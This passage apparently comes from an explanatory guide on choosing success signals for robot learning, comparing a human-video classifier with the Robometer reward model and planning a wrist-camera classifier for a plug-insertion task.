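The class score is worth using on any task where it ranks the recordings clearly better than the reward model does. It may also suit a group that trains in simulation, where scoring every frame with Robometer's roughly 4-billion-parameter network would be slow, because a small classifier runs only once per episode. For a group with a real robot and forty coarse tasks, the human-video classifier is now a second choice.

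The other group has one precise task, which is to insert a plug into a socket. From across the table, a plug that is two millimetres short of fully inserted looks almost the same as a finished one. *Robometer* acknowledges that its model has no direct access to contact forces and may miss such failures until they become visible. Human video is unlikely to help either, since a label such as "plugging something into something" doesn't specify how far the plug must go in.

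This group should first look for a sensor that can detect success without video, such as an electrical circuit that the plug closes. If that isn't possible, the group should train a classifier on close-up images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The group might record 100 separate successful insertions and 600 near-misses, with the plug half inserted, tilted or resting on the rim. At ten seconds each, this takes about two hours. It should record another 600 near-misses for testing, the number needed to rule out an error rate above 0.5%.

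The robot can then start from a few demonstrations and practise with the classifier's output as its reward. If the robot rarely reaches the socket, the group can add Robometer's progress score to guide its approach, while still using only the classifier to judge whether the plug is in.
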